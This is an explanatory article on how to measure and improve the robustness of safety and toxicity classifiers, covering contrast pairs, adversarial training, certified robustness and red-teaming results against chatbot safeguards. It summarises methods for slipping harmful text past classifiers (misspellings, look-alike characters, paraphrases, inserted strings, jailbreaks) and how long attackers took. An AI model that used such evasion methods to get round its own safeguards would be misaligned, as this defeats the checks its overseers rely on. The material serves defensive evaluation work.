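A classifier that responds to meaning must change its label when an edit changes the correct label. Contrast pairs test this with similar texts that need different labels. For example, "This is what the bullies wrote: you are a clown" and "This is what I think: you are a clown" share most of their words, but only the second insults the reader. A classifier that always gives the same label is perfectly consistent on paraphrases but never labels both texts in a contrast pair correctly. Random guessing labels both correctly in a quarter of pairs.

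Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made such tests for ten existing datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well made small edits to its test items, usually changing the correct label. They avoided consulting a model while editing, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes. The researchers then measured contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model labels the original and every edited version correctly.

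They edited 488 film reviews to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. For example, they changed a film that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience into one that creates a deep connection. BERT's accuracy was 93.8 percent on the original test set and 84.2 percent on the edited reviews, and it got both versions right in 77.8 percent of pairs. The two error rates, 6.2 and 15.8 percent, add up to almost the 22.2 percent of pairs that BERT failed. In nearly all of those pairs, it was therefore probably wrong about just one version, and so gave opposite reviews the same label. People scored about 94 percent on both versions, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder to understand.

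*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to hate speech. It has 18 tests with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless sentences that resemble them, 3,728 sentences in all. Two tests cover negation. In one, a negated positive statement is hateful, and in the other, a negated hateful statement is harmless. A mild equivalent of the second is "Nobody deserves to be called a clown."

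| Classifier | Hateful sentences with negation | Harmless sentences with negation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 96.4% | 3.8% | 50.1% |
| SiftNinja | 2.9% | 96.2% | 49.6% |

Perspective flagged nearly everything in both tests, and SiftNinja, another commercial service, flagged almost nothing. Both were highly consistent, but neither distinguished the two kinds of sentence better than chance.

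Perspective also caught 89 percent of hateful sentences with swapped letters, so it would have passed a 70 percent mark on that test. But it correctly classified only 16 percent of harmless sentences that quote hate speech in order to condemn it. These results are from 2020, and later classifiers have done far better on HateCheck. But a classifier can still do well on misspellings and badly on quoted hate speech if it reacts to a few strong words in any context.

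*XSTest* (2023) matches its harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts with 200 unsafe ones that differ from them as little as possible. The unsafe prompts are needed because a chatbot that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones alone. For images, *SafetyPairs* (2025) provides more than 1,500 pairs that differ only in what makes one of them unsafe, and guard models did worse on these than on ordinary images. Some developers now also use contrast pairs in training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, includes harmless "mirrors" of harmful texts.

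Contrast pairs can show that a model misses a distinction. But as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, passing them doesn't show that the model would draw every similar distinction correctly, because nobody can write all the possible edits.

### When robustness goes too far

Making a classifier ignore more changes can make it ignore changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this excessive invariance and demonstrates it on pictures of handwritten digits. Another team had proved that its classifier would keep the correct label on at least 87 percent of test pictures under any change that altered no pixel's value by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

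Tramèr and colleagues tried to turn one digit into another while staying within that limit. They made 100 pictures with a program and 50 by hand, and 40 people labelled samples of them. On the program's pictures, the classifier gave the original label 96 percent of the time, but its label matched the people's only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade pictures, it matched theirs 12 percent of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the old label for pictures that now showed a different digit.

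The same problem arises in text whenever a rule measures similarity badly. Any limit on edits that is loose enough to turn "A delightful picture" into "I enjoyed this movie a great deal" also allows "now worth seeing" to become "not worth seeing". A classifier that never changes its label within that limit must get one of the "worth seeing" phrases wrong. A strict limit excludes the "delightful picture" paraphrase, so the test doesn't check whether the classifier gives both versions the same label.

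A better similarity measure would help, but a perfect one is out of reach. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. They argue that if a measure always placed texts with the same correct label closer together than texts with different labels, anyone could label a new text correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. The same argument applies to paraphrase judges, because a judge that never accepted a paraphrase with a changed label would already have to distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones.

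A classifier should give paraphrases the same label and contrast pairs different labels. These requirements conflict only when some of the allowed changes alter the correct label. If every paraphrase keeps the correct label, a perfect classifier can meet both. In practice, some paraphrases change it, and training a classifier to give them the original label teaches it to ignore real differences.

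Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured the effect in text. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained BERT on sentences with random synonym replacements, then attacked it in two ways. Synonym attacks succeed if they change the model's label without changing the correct one. Antonym attacks replace one word with its opposite and succeed if the model keeps its old label. This training cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36 to 11 percent, but raised that of antonym attacks from 56 to 63 percent. For RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56 to 67 percent.

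The losses are smaller than the gains. An antonym also doesn't always change the correct label, so the model may have been right in some of the cases counted as successful attacks. Chen, Ji and Evans also reduced both rates by training on synonyms and antonyms together, though synonym attacks then succeeded more often than after training on synonyms alone. They tried toxic comments too, but left them out because adding toxic words fooled the model almost every time. The size of the trade-off in safety classifiers is therefore still unclear.

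### What a low flip rate does establish

A changed label is better evidence than an unchanged one, because if two texts have the same correct label and a classifier labels them differently, exactly one of its labels is wrong. If a classifier gives different labels to the two texts in 20 percent of such pairs, its error rate must be at least 10 percent, averaged over the originals and the paraphrases. The operator can calculate this minimum without knowing any correct labels, provided that each paraphrase has the same correct label as its original.

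Inferring robustness from a low flip rate requires correct labels for the originals. If the classifier gets a seed right and never flips on its paraphrases, it is right about every version tested. So

worst-case accuracy ≥ accuracy on originals − label flip rate

where worst-case accuracy covers the originals and the sampled paraphrases. A classifier with 95 percent accuracy on the originals and a label flip rate of 3 percent gets at least 92 percent of the seeds right in every version. With 60 percent accuracy and no flips at all, the figure is only 60 percent.

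An operator should calculate the label flip rate separately for harmful and harmless texts. If 1 percent of posts are harmful, an overall flip rate of 1 percent could mean that every harmful post has a wording that gets through. Results on harmless text can't rule this out. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examined how guards' labels change when a chatbot adds retrieved documents to the conversation. Llama Guard 4 had the fewest flips on harmless queries but was the least robust guard on harmful ones.

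## What happens when classifiers are trained to pass these tests?

A developer whose classifier fails on altered text can repair the text before classifying it, or train the classifier on altered text. Both methods usually raise the score on the kinds of edit the developer anticipated, but they help less with other kinds. Some training also makes the classifier flag more harmless text.

### Cleaning up the text first

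Input clean-up turns unusual spellings into ordinary ones before the classifier computes a score. A typical program works in four steps:

1. Replace special characters that are variants of plain letters, and delete invisible ones.
2. Replace look-alikes from other alphabets, and digits inside words, with the letters they resemble ("cl0wn" becomes "clown").
3. Join letters that spaces or symbols separate ("c l o w n").
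4. Replace each word that isn't in a dictionary with the nearest word that is ("complte" becomes "complete").

The first step is reliable because the program only has to look up each character in a table. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) includes an altered tweet in which a "t" comes from a set of typewriter-style letters, and this step would change it back to an ordinary "t". The second step needs more care, because a program that changed every 1 to "l" and every 0 to "o" would turn a film's running time of "101 minutes" into "lol minutes".

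Spelling correction involves guessing. "Cown" is one letter away from "clown", "crown", "down" and "cow". If the program picks "crown", then "You are a cown" becomes "You are a crown", and the correction removes the insult. A corrector that uses the rest of the sentence would guess better, but it is another model that can make mistakes. A dictionary also can't catch a typo that produces a real word, such as "now" for "not".

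Clean-up doesn't help with replaced words or paraphrases, because a sentence like "A beguiling film with a first-rate cast" contains no errors to correct. It can be very effective against the edits it covers. If the program turns every allowed version of a text into the same string, the classifier has to give them all the same label, though that label may still be wrong.

### Training on altered texts

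Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data. Bespalov and colleagues did it as follows:

1. Train the classifier on ordinary texts.
2. Search for altered versions of those texts that the classifier gets wrong, until their number reaches a set share of the training data.
3. Give each altered text the label of its original and add it to the data.
4. Continue training on the enlarged set.

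The ToxicTrap search method combines misspellings, look-alike characters and replacement words, and it alters only toxic texts. It was tested against three classifiers before and after adversarial training. F1 is measured on unaltered text.

| Classifier and training | Attack success, before | After | F1, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, trained on one search method | 72% | 11% | 0.730 | 0.738 |
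| Tweets, trained on five search methods | 72% | 6% | 0.730 | 0.685 |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 99% | 60% | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Wikipedia comments, several types of toxicity | 99% | 72% | 0.587 | 0.594 |

Training on a single method did not reduce performance on ordinary text. But the search still succeeded more than half the time on Wikipedia comments. Comments are longer than tweets, which probably gives the search more words to try.

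Bespalov and colleagues call ToxicTrap an unseen attack for the classifier trained on five attack methods, since it wasn't one of the five. However, one of the five was a version of TextBugger, which uses the same kinds of edit, so only the combination was new. This classifier also recognised less toxicity in ordinary tweets, with average recall falling from 0.71 to 0.64. The attack search targets only texts that the classifier has caught, so some of the texts that were easiest to alter may no longer have been counted.

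The third step can also add wrong labels. One of ToxicTrap's successful attacks replaces a swear word in a complaint about a concert tour with "lousy". A developer who copied the original label to the new sentence would train the classifier to treat "lousy" as offensive.

### Fewer misses and more false alarms

Zhu and colleagues tested adversarial training on a larger scale with TaeBench, most of which comes from variants of ToxicTrap. They trained detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, with and without altered texts. For the last row of the table, they also added altered harmless texts, repeating the roughly 1,500 they had until there were as many as there were altered toxic texts.

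| Altered texts added to the training data | F1 on ordinary text | Misses, altered toxic text | False alarms, altered harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 54% | 2% |
| Toxic, unfiltered | 82.6% | 23% | 24% |
| Toxic, filtered | 82.8% | 23% | 23% |
| Toxic and harmless, filtered and balanced | 82.4% | 23% | 4% |

On a test of only altered toxic texts, the first classifier would score 46 percent and the other three about 77 percent, so adversarial training would get detoxify past a 70 percent pass mark. But the second and third classifiers reached that score partly by flagging more altered text, whether toxic or harmless. Training on filtered toxic examples raised average accuracy across toxic and harmless texts only from 72 to 77 percent, while training on the balanced set raised it to 87 percent.

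The false alarm rates for detoxify seem to come from very few texts. They match whole-number counts out of 126, the number of altered harmless tweets in the test data, but not out of the 1,575 altered harmless comments. If so, balancing the data cut the false alarms from 29 texts to 5. The results are less encouraging for a second classifier, DistilBERT, whose rates do match counts out of the 1,575 comments. Its false alarm rate rose from 56 to 75 percent after training on altered toxic texts, and fell only to 53 percent with the balanced set. Its miss rate fell from 75 to 16 percent with the balanced set.

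Filtering out invalid texts made little difference to the training. A modest share of wrong labels may matter less in a large training set than in a test set, where each one lowers even a perfect classifier's score. The test texts came from the same search methods as the training texts, so these results only cover the kinds of edits the classifiers were trained on.

### Edits the classifier has not trained on

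A developer can test adversarial training more fairly by training on one kind of edit and testing on another. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* with classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, on tasks that included spam and film reviews. To alter a text, they searched for a short string of mostly meaningless word fragments to add to the end. In each round of training, they altered 200 more texts to fool the current version of the classifier, then trained it on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts.

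On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent in five rounds of training, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. The training also helped against a weaker search method that adds a different string in the same place.

Howe and colleagues then moved the string to other positions. When it came 90 percent of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their robustness, but the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, the training didn't reliably help models of any size. That last test took a lot of compute, so they ran it only once per model. Still, moving a meaningless string is a much smaller change than going from misspellings to sarcasm.

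Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size, when the developer doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, an attacker needed more computing power to succeed equally often, but less than twice as much. An attacker who also doubles their computing power will therefore succeed more often. This advantage shrank as the models got larger, and the researchers think it could eventually reverse.

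Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared more kinds of training in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They studied models that rank search results or score chatbot replies, not safety classifiers, but these models also give each text a score that someone might want to raise or lower. The table shows how often edits succeeded against their reranker, which orders search results. A simple edit inserts, deletes or swaps characters or words. Higher ranking quality scores are better.

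| Training | Simple edits | Word swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 94% | 21% | 61.5 |
| With simple edits | 76% | 91% | 23% | 62.1 |
| With inserted sentences | 96% | 96% | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| With paraphrases | 96% | 95% | 21% | 62.3 |
| Combination | 81% | 92% | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated the weakness to them but didn't reduce the other weaknesses. Combined training, which left out paraphrases, came close to the best result against both simple edits and inserted sentences. In the model that scores chatbot replies, training on inserted sentences alone did help against simple edits, cutting their success rate from 93 to 85 percent.

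The paraphrase training rewarded the reranker for giving a text and its paraphrase similar scores, much like the consistency training that Pinneri and Louizos used on guard models. The paraphrase training gave the reranker almost no protection against the other edits. Tamber and colleagues didn't test whether it helped against someone searching for a damaging paraphrase, which would be the more relevant test for a chatbot's guard model.

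The success rates are high partly because the search could score up to 131,072 versions of a text. Fooling the reranker with simple edits took 122 steps on average before training and 273 after the combined training, so the model had become harder to fool even where it still failed.

### Redwood's attempt to eliminate failures

In 2022, the safety research organisation Redwood Research tried to train a classifier that would almost never fail. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had a language model add a sentence to a story and used a classifier to block any sentence in which a character gets hurt. They ran three rounds of adversarial training. The first used about 1,500 texts that contractors wrote to fool the classifier, and the second used about 12,500 machine paraphrases of such texts. The third used about 4,900 texts that contractors rewrote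 with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a contractor to find a failure | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| The same, with the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Misses among 2,447 ordinary texts with an injury | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms on ordinary texts | 25.5% | 24.5% |

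About 2.4 percent of the ordinary texts described an injury, and only 0.002 percent of all the texts both described one and got past the classifier. The classifier did just as well before the adversarial training. The low miss rate came from an extremely strict decision threshold of about 0.002, which also blocked a quarter of the harmless texts. Blocking them did little harm here because the language model could write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A threshold this strict wouldn't be practical for a forum, which can't ask a quarter of its users to write a different post.

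Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the training had made the classifier more robust to attacks like those it had trained on, without harming its ordinary performance. Texts that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, so the training had probably not created many new weaknesses. The remaining failures also seemed less blatant, although one researcher made that judgement by rating ten texts per classifier.

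Critics replied that doubling the effort is a small gain when the aim is to rule out failures. The team later agreed with much of this and said its first announcement had been too positive. One researcher found a blatant failure in the final classifier after about 40 minutes with the tool. The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise features specific to the contractors' texts, which would raise its score on more such texts without making it much better at recognising injuries.

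### Proofs that cover every allowed edit

Certified robustness methods prove that no edit within a defined set changes the classifier's label, instead of searching for edits that do. *CluCERT* (2025) defines the certified radius of a text as a number of words. The label stays the same if up to that many words are changed, no matter which words they are or how they are changed.

The simplest way to prove that synonym substitutions can't change a classifier's label is to test every combination. If "superb" and "charming" each have three allowed synonyms, "A charming film with a superb cast" has 4 × 4 = 16 versions, which a program can easily check. Twenty such words would give about a trillion versions. In 2019, two teams avoided testing each version by calculating with ranges. For each word, they found the lowest and highest value at each position in the vectors of its allowed synonyms, then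 calculated how far those ranges could move the classifier's final score. If even the worst possible score gives the correct label, so does every combination of synonyms. But the calculated range is often wider than the true one, so the method can fail to certify a text even when no substitution would change its label. The proof also doesn't cover a version with one added word.

Randomised smoothing also covers added and removed words. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes each word of each copy with a fixed probability p, classifies what remains of each copy, and returns the most common label. If somebody replaces r words, all r are deleted from a copy with probability pʳ, which leaves the same text as if there had been no edits. The edits can therefore change each label's share of the copies by at most 1 − pʳ.

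Suppose p is 0.9 and a long, insulting post gets 95 percent of the votes for "harmful" and 5 percent for "harmless".

| Words replaced | Largest possible change | "Harmful", at least | "Harmless", at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 points | 54% | 46% |
| 6 | 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47 points | 48% | 52% |

No choice of five replacements can change the label, so the certified radius is 5. With six, the proof no longer works, although the label might still hold. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that the same limit applies when some of the edits add or remove words. In general, the radius is the largest whole number r for which

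pʳ ≥ 1 − (winning share − runner-up's share) / 2

Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 6 when p is 0.9. (In practice, the program estimates the shares from 4,000 random copies, so the guarantee holds with 95 percent confidence.)

A larger p gives a larger radius but leaves the classifier fewer words. On film reviews averaging 231 words, deleting 90 percent of the words lowered accuracy from 93.5 to 88.3 percent, and the median certified radius was two words. On spam emails of similar length, accuracy fell only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent, and the median radius was six words. *CERT-ED* suggests that sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not". Insults are probably more like film reviews than spam in this respect. They are also often short, and with p at 0.9, 59 percent of the copies of "You are a complete clown" would contain no words.

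*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantees by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts. This increased the average certified radius by more than 50 percent and the median number of covered versions by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The second figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because each additional edit can put any of some 50,000 vocabulary items in any position. In *CERT-ED*'s results, going from a radius of two words to six multiplied the number of covered versions by about 10²⁴. Most of those versions are nonsense that nobody would post. *RS-Del* (2023), which introduced the deletion method, also lets developers trade robustness between labels, so they could make a safety classifier's "harmful" label harder to overturn than its "harmless" label.

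Smoothing also helps against edits outside the certified radius. On film reviews, TextFooler cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 8 percent and the smoothed one's to 54 percent. However, these tests counted an attack's search as a failure if it took more than ten minutes, and a smoothed classifier is slow because it labels many copies of each text. On one set of news articles, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 93.2 percent both before and after one type of attack, but every search had run out of time.

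Like any other limit on edits, a radius can't cover all paraphrases without also covering texts that need a different label. A certificate covering the six word-level edits needed to turn "A delightful picture" into "I enjoyed this movie a great deal" would also guarantee that the classifier labels "A dreadful picture" positive. Synonym lists avoid some of these errors but leave out most rewordings. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

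The share of texts that a classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate is a lower limit on its worst-case accuracy for the edits the certificate covers. Testing, which searches for edits that cause errors, can give only an upper limit. The lower limit stays valid even if the developer trained the classifier specifically to raise it.

### What a score means after training for the test

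Training a classifier to pass a test of altered texts can raise its score more than it improves detection of the altered texts people actually write. Suppose half of a forum's altered insults are misspelled and half are reworded, and a classifier catches 60 percent of each kind. A test made only of misspellings gives a score of 60 percent, which is also the share of all altered insults the classifier catches. The developer then trains it on misspellings, and it catches 90 percent of them but still 60 percent of rewordings. The test score rises by 30 points, but the share of all altered insults caught rises by only 15 points, to 75 percent. If people notice that misspellings no longer work and nine in ten altered insults become rewordings, the classifier catches 63 percent of all altered insults, while its test score stays at 90 percent.

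The developer in this example raised the score by training on the output of a similar program, without using the test's own texts, unlike cases where a public test set gets into the training data. The 90 percent score correctly measures how the classifier handles those misspellings, and the improvement is real for people who make them by accident. Before the training, though, the score may also have been evidence about other kinds of edits, because a more capable classifier tends to handle several kinds better. Once a developer has trained for one kind, a high score on it is much weaker evidence about the rest.

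This can also make comparisons misleading. A classifier trained on misspellings can score higher on a misspelling test than one that wasn't, even if it is worse at everything else. For example, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's average on disguised Russian partly reflects its training on most of those disguises. Its miss rate is much higher on informal rewrites, which weren't part of that training, and that rate probably better predicts how it would handle a new way of rewording a request.

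## What should be reported besides accuracy on a fixed set?

Reporting a separate miss rate for each kind of edit can reveal weaknesses that an average hides, such as HiveTraceGuard-Pro's weakness on informal rewrites. But a developer can lower every miss rate by lowering the decision threshold, which also increases false alarms, so miss rates are comparable only between classifiers with the same false alarm rate.

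### Misses at an equal false alarm rate

An evaluator can equalise the false alarms in three steps:

1. Score a large set of harmless texts with each classifier.
2. Set each classifier's decision threshold so that it flags the same share of them, such as 1 percent.
3. Keep that threshold and measure the miss rate for each kind of edit.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that stop Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set decision thresholds to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two of the systems flagged 0.073 and 0.038 percent of real traffic, so equal rates on one set of harmless texts don't guarantee equal rates elsewhere. Another classifier flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers it was compared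 with, despite having the same rate on WildChat.

Disguised text can cause much larger differences, as leetspeak did for Granite Guardian, so the evaluator should also publish the false alarm rate on altered harmless texts for each kind of edit. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a chatbot test, pairs each of its roughly 1,000 adversarial prompts with a harmless one and reports separate scores for the two sets.

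The main difficulty is collecting enough harmless text. If a classifier flags 10 of 10,000 harmless texts, its true false alarm rate could be from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. The method also fails for classifiers whose scores are nearly all zero or one.

### The loss compared with unaltered text

MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes AI benchmarks, measures how much less safe a chatbot's replies become when someone alters the prompts to get past its safeguards. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced version 0.5 of this benchmark and defined

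Resilience Gap = safe replies to ordinary prompts (%) − safe replies to altered prompts (%)

For a classifier, the equivalent is the rise in the miss rate.

Goel and colleagues tested 39 chatbots on 1,200 ordinary prompts and on altered versions of them. These are the averages for two of the 12 kinds of harm and for all 12 together.

| | Safe replies, ordinary prompts | Safe replies, altered prompts | Gap |
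|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 points |
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 points |
| All | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 points |

An evaluator should publish the scores before and after the edits along with the gap between them, because the gap alone can mislead. The chatbots gave a larger share of safe replies about hate than about sexual content, both before and after the edits, but the gap was four times as large for hate, which makes them look more robust on sexual content. The gap for sexual content is small because the chatbots started with a lower score there, and a classifier that misses everything would have no gap. Dividing the gap by the starting score doesn't fix this, since the loss is then 11 percent for sexual content and 29 percent for hate, which still makes the chatbots look more robust on sexual content.

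The gap also depends on the mix of edits. In version 0.5 every kind of edit counts equally, and the weakest had almost no effect. Adding more kinds of weak edit would shrink the gap without making any chatbot safer.

Some of the gap may come from the judge, a language model that classified replies as safe or unsafe. In a check on altered versions of 921 labelled items, it passed 17.1 percent of the unsafe replies and flagged 29.7 percent of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates would give a perfectly safe chatbot a score of only 70.3 percent, but the 39 chatbots averaged 79.9 percent on ordinary prompts. The judge therefore probably made fewer mistakes on replies to ordinary prompts than to altered ones, which would widen the gap.

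MLCommons released version 0.7 of its jailbreak benchmark in February 2026 without any scores. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, explain that they didn't yet know how reliable the judge was for each kind of attack. They propose classifying attacks into families and reporting results for each one, and they warn that scores can improve just because the set of attacks has changed. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for early 2026, but in June it still listed the version 0.5 draft as the available one.

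### Success by number of tries

Goel and colleagues say that their score doesn't assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A success-by-tries curve addresses this by showing, for each number of tries k, the share of harmful seeds for which at least one of k versions gets past the classifier. If the classifier misses c of a seed's m versions, the chance that k versions drawn at random include a miss is

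1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The curve is the average over all seeds. Unlike a calculation from the average miss rate, it needs no assumption about how misses cluster.

Here are two invented classifiers, each tested on four insults with ten versions per insult.

| | Versions missed, by insult | One try | Three tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
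| Classifier P | 0, 0, 1, 5 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Classifier Q | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 15% | 42% | 100% |

Classifiers P and Q have the same miss rate, but someone with ten tries at each insult gets every insult past Q and only half of them past P.

The curve takes more work to produce than a single miss rate because people have to check that every version is still an insult. It extends only to the number of versions tested, and it still assumes the rewording is random.

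### Forecasting rare failures

A service that handles millions of requests will have failures that don't appear in a test of 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so every request has some probability p of producing a harmful reply, even if the reply in the test was safe. The researchers estimated p for each test request and extrapolated from the ten highest values.

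The extrapolation assumes that, for the riskiest of n requests,

−log(−log p) = a + b × log n

so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 0.75. The first two rows come from the test and the other two are forecasts.

| Number of requests | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest | p for the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
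| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast to decide whether to test further, but not to promise a particular failure rate.

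The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests and that nobody adapts to the chatbot's replies. It also needs a probability for each request, but many classifiers always give the same text the same label. An evaluator could instead use the share of a seed's paraphrases that get through, but 25 paraphrases are too few to distinguish a share of 1 percent from zero.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used paraphrases to test a chatbot rather than a safety classifier. It generated 25 paraphrases for each of 309 requests and used 30 percent of the resulting texts to forecast the risk in the other 70 percent. The forecasts were close, but forecasting the risk in a group about twice as large is much easier than in one a hundred times as large. The forecasts also rely on the range of risks already observed, so they can't predict a request riskier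 than any in the test.

### How long people take to find a failure

When failures are rare, an evaluator can pay people to look for them and record how long they take, as Redwood Research did with its injury classifier. Britain's AI Security Institute does this with commercial chatbots. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its experts needed 10 minutes to get one system to answer a range of forbidden biology questions, and over 7 hours for another released six months later. The experts succeeded both times, so recording only success or failure would have shown no improvement.

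The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that in 2026 the same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's then newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI finds that safeguards are usually easier to defeat outside biology, so the shorter time doesn't show that this chatbot's safeguards are slightly weaker than those of the 7-hour system.

Cunningham and colleagues give the most detailed figures for classifiers. They paid people to find a single method that would make Claude answer eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares four classifier systems, with intervals calculated from the published counts.

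| System | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts (95% interval) | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10–32) | 0.073% |
| Reads replies together with prompts | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1–32) | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheaper first stage | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3–21) | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1–28) | 0.050% |

People spent about 1,736 hours trying to defeat the final system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in the required detail. This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but not that it is harder to defeat than the others. Even if its true failure rate were the previous generation's 19 per million, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one failure about 12 percent of the time. People also refine attempts that nearly worked, so the attempts aren't independent and the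 real uncertainty is larger.

The person who found the one failure took 30 hours. Including the people who searched and found nothing, the total was 1,736 hours. Both figures are correct measures of how much effort a failure took.

The final system flagged 0.05 percent of all queries during December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate could be lower. Anthropic also reports an 87 percent drop from the original classifiers' 0.38 percent, while the drop from the previous-generation system in the table is about 32 percent.

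The effort needed also depends on who is searching. Nobody in the paid programme found a method that got the third system in the table to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal methods with substantial effort and automated tools.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measured this difference on four chatbots. It counted an attack as successful if the attack worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of 500 that experts helped to assemble. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. No attack of either kind succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

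FAR.AI converts the results into the cost of finding a successful attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $58 for Grok and more than $14,000 for two chatbots on which no attack succeeded, so the second figure is only a lower limit. Both figures apply only to someone using FAR.AI's tools. Costs are easier to compare than hours of human work when programs do much of the work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that defeats even the best-defended systems, so hours of human work may soon be a poor guide to how long a system would resist attack.

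Hours and dollars also don't measure how much harm a failure could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a scale that rates each failure from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the method works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026 and that the group advises against relying on it yet.

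### An example report

Guard models have no common evaluation standard, according to Artificial Analysis, so a report has to describe its test in full. Here is an example report for an imaginary classifier that hides insults on a film forum.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | An insult aimed at another user is harmful; everything else is harmless |
| Seed source | 500 insults that readers reported and moderators confirmed, and 500 randomly chosen harmless posts, all from October 2026; no classifier helped to choose them |
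| Class mix | Half harmful, half harmless, before and after editing |
| Perturbation set | For each seed, one version with random typing errors, one with look-alike characters and five paraphrases by a language model; no search against any classifier |
| Label check | Three people read every altered text; they rejected 1 percent of the misspellings and 8 percent of the paraphrases, and the evaluator replaced those |
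| Decision threshold | Flags 1 percent of 10,000 other harmless posts; the same for every test |
| Training | The developer trained on misspellings but not on paraphrases |

The results follow, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The paraphrase rates are averages over the five versions, and their intervals are calculated with each seed, not each paraphrase, as one independent observation.

| Text | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
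|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8% (6–11) | 1% (0.4–2.3) |
| Typing errors | 12% (9–15) | 2% (1.1–3.6) |
| Look-alike characters | 15% (12–18) | 12% (9–15) |
| Paraphrases | 30% (27–33) | 3% (1.8–4.2) |

| Other measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Insults with at least one paraphrase that gets through | 30% in one try, 45% in three, 51% (47–55) in five |
| Seeds whose five paraphrases all get the same label | 61% (57–65) of insults, 94% (92–96) of harmless posts |
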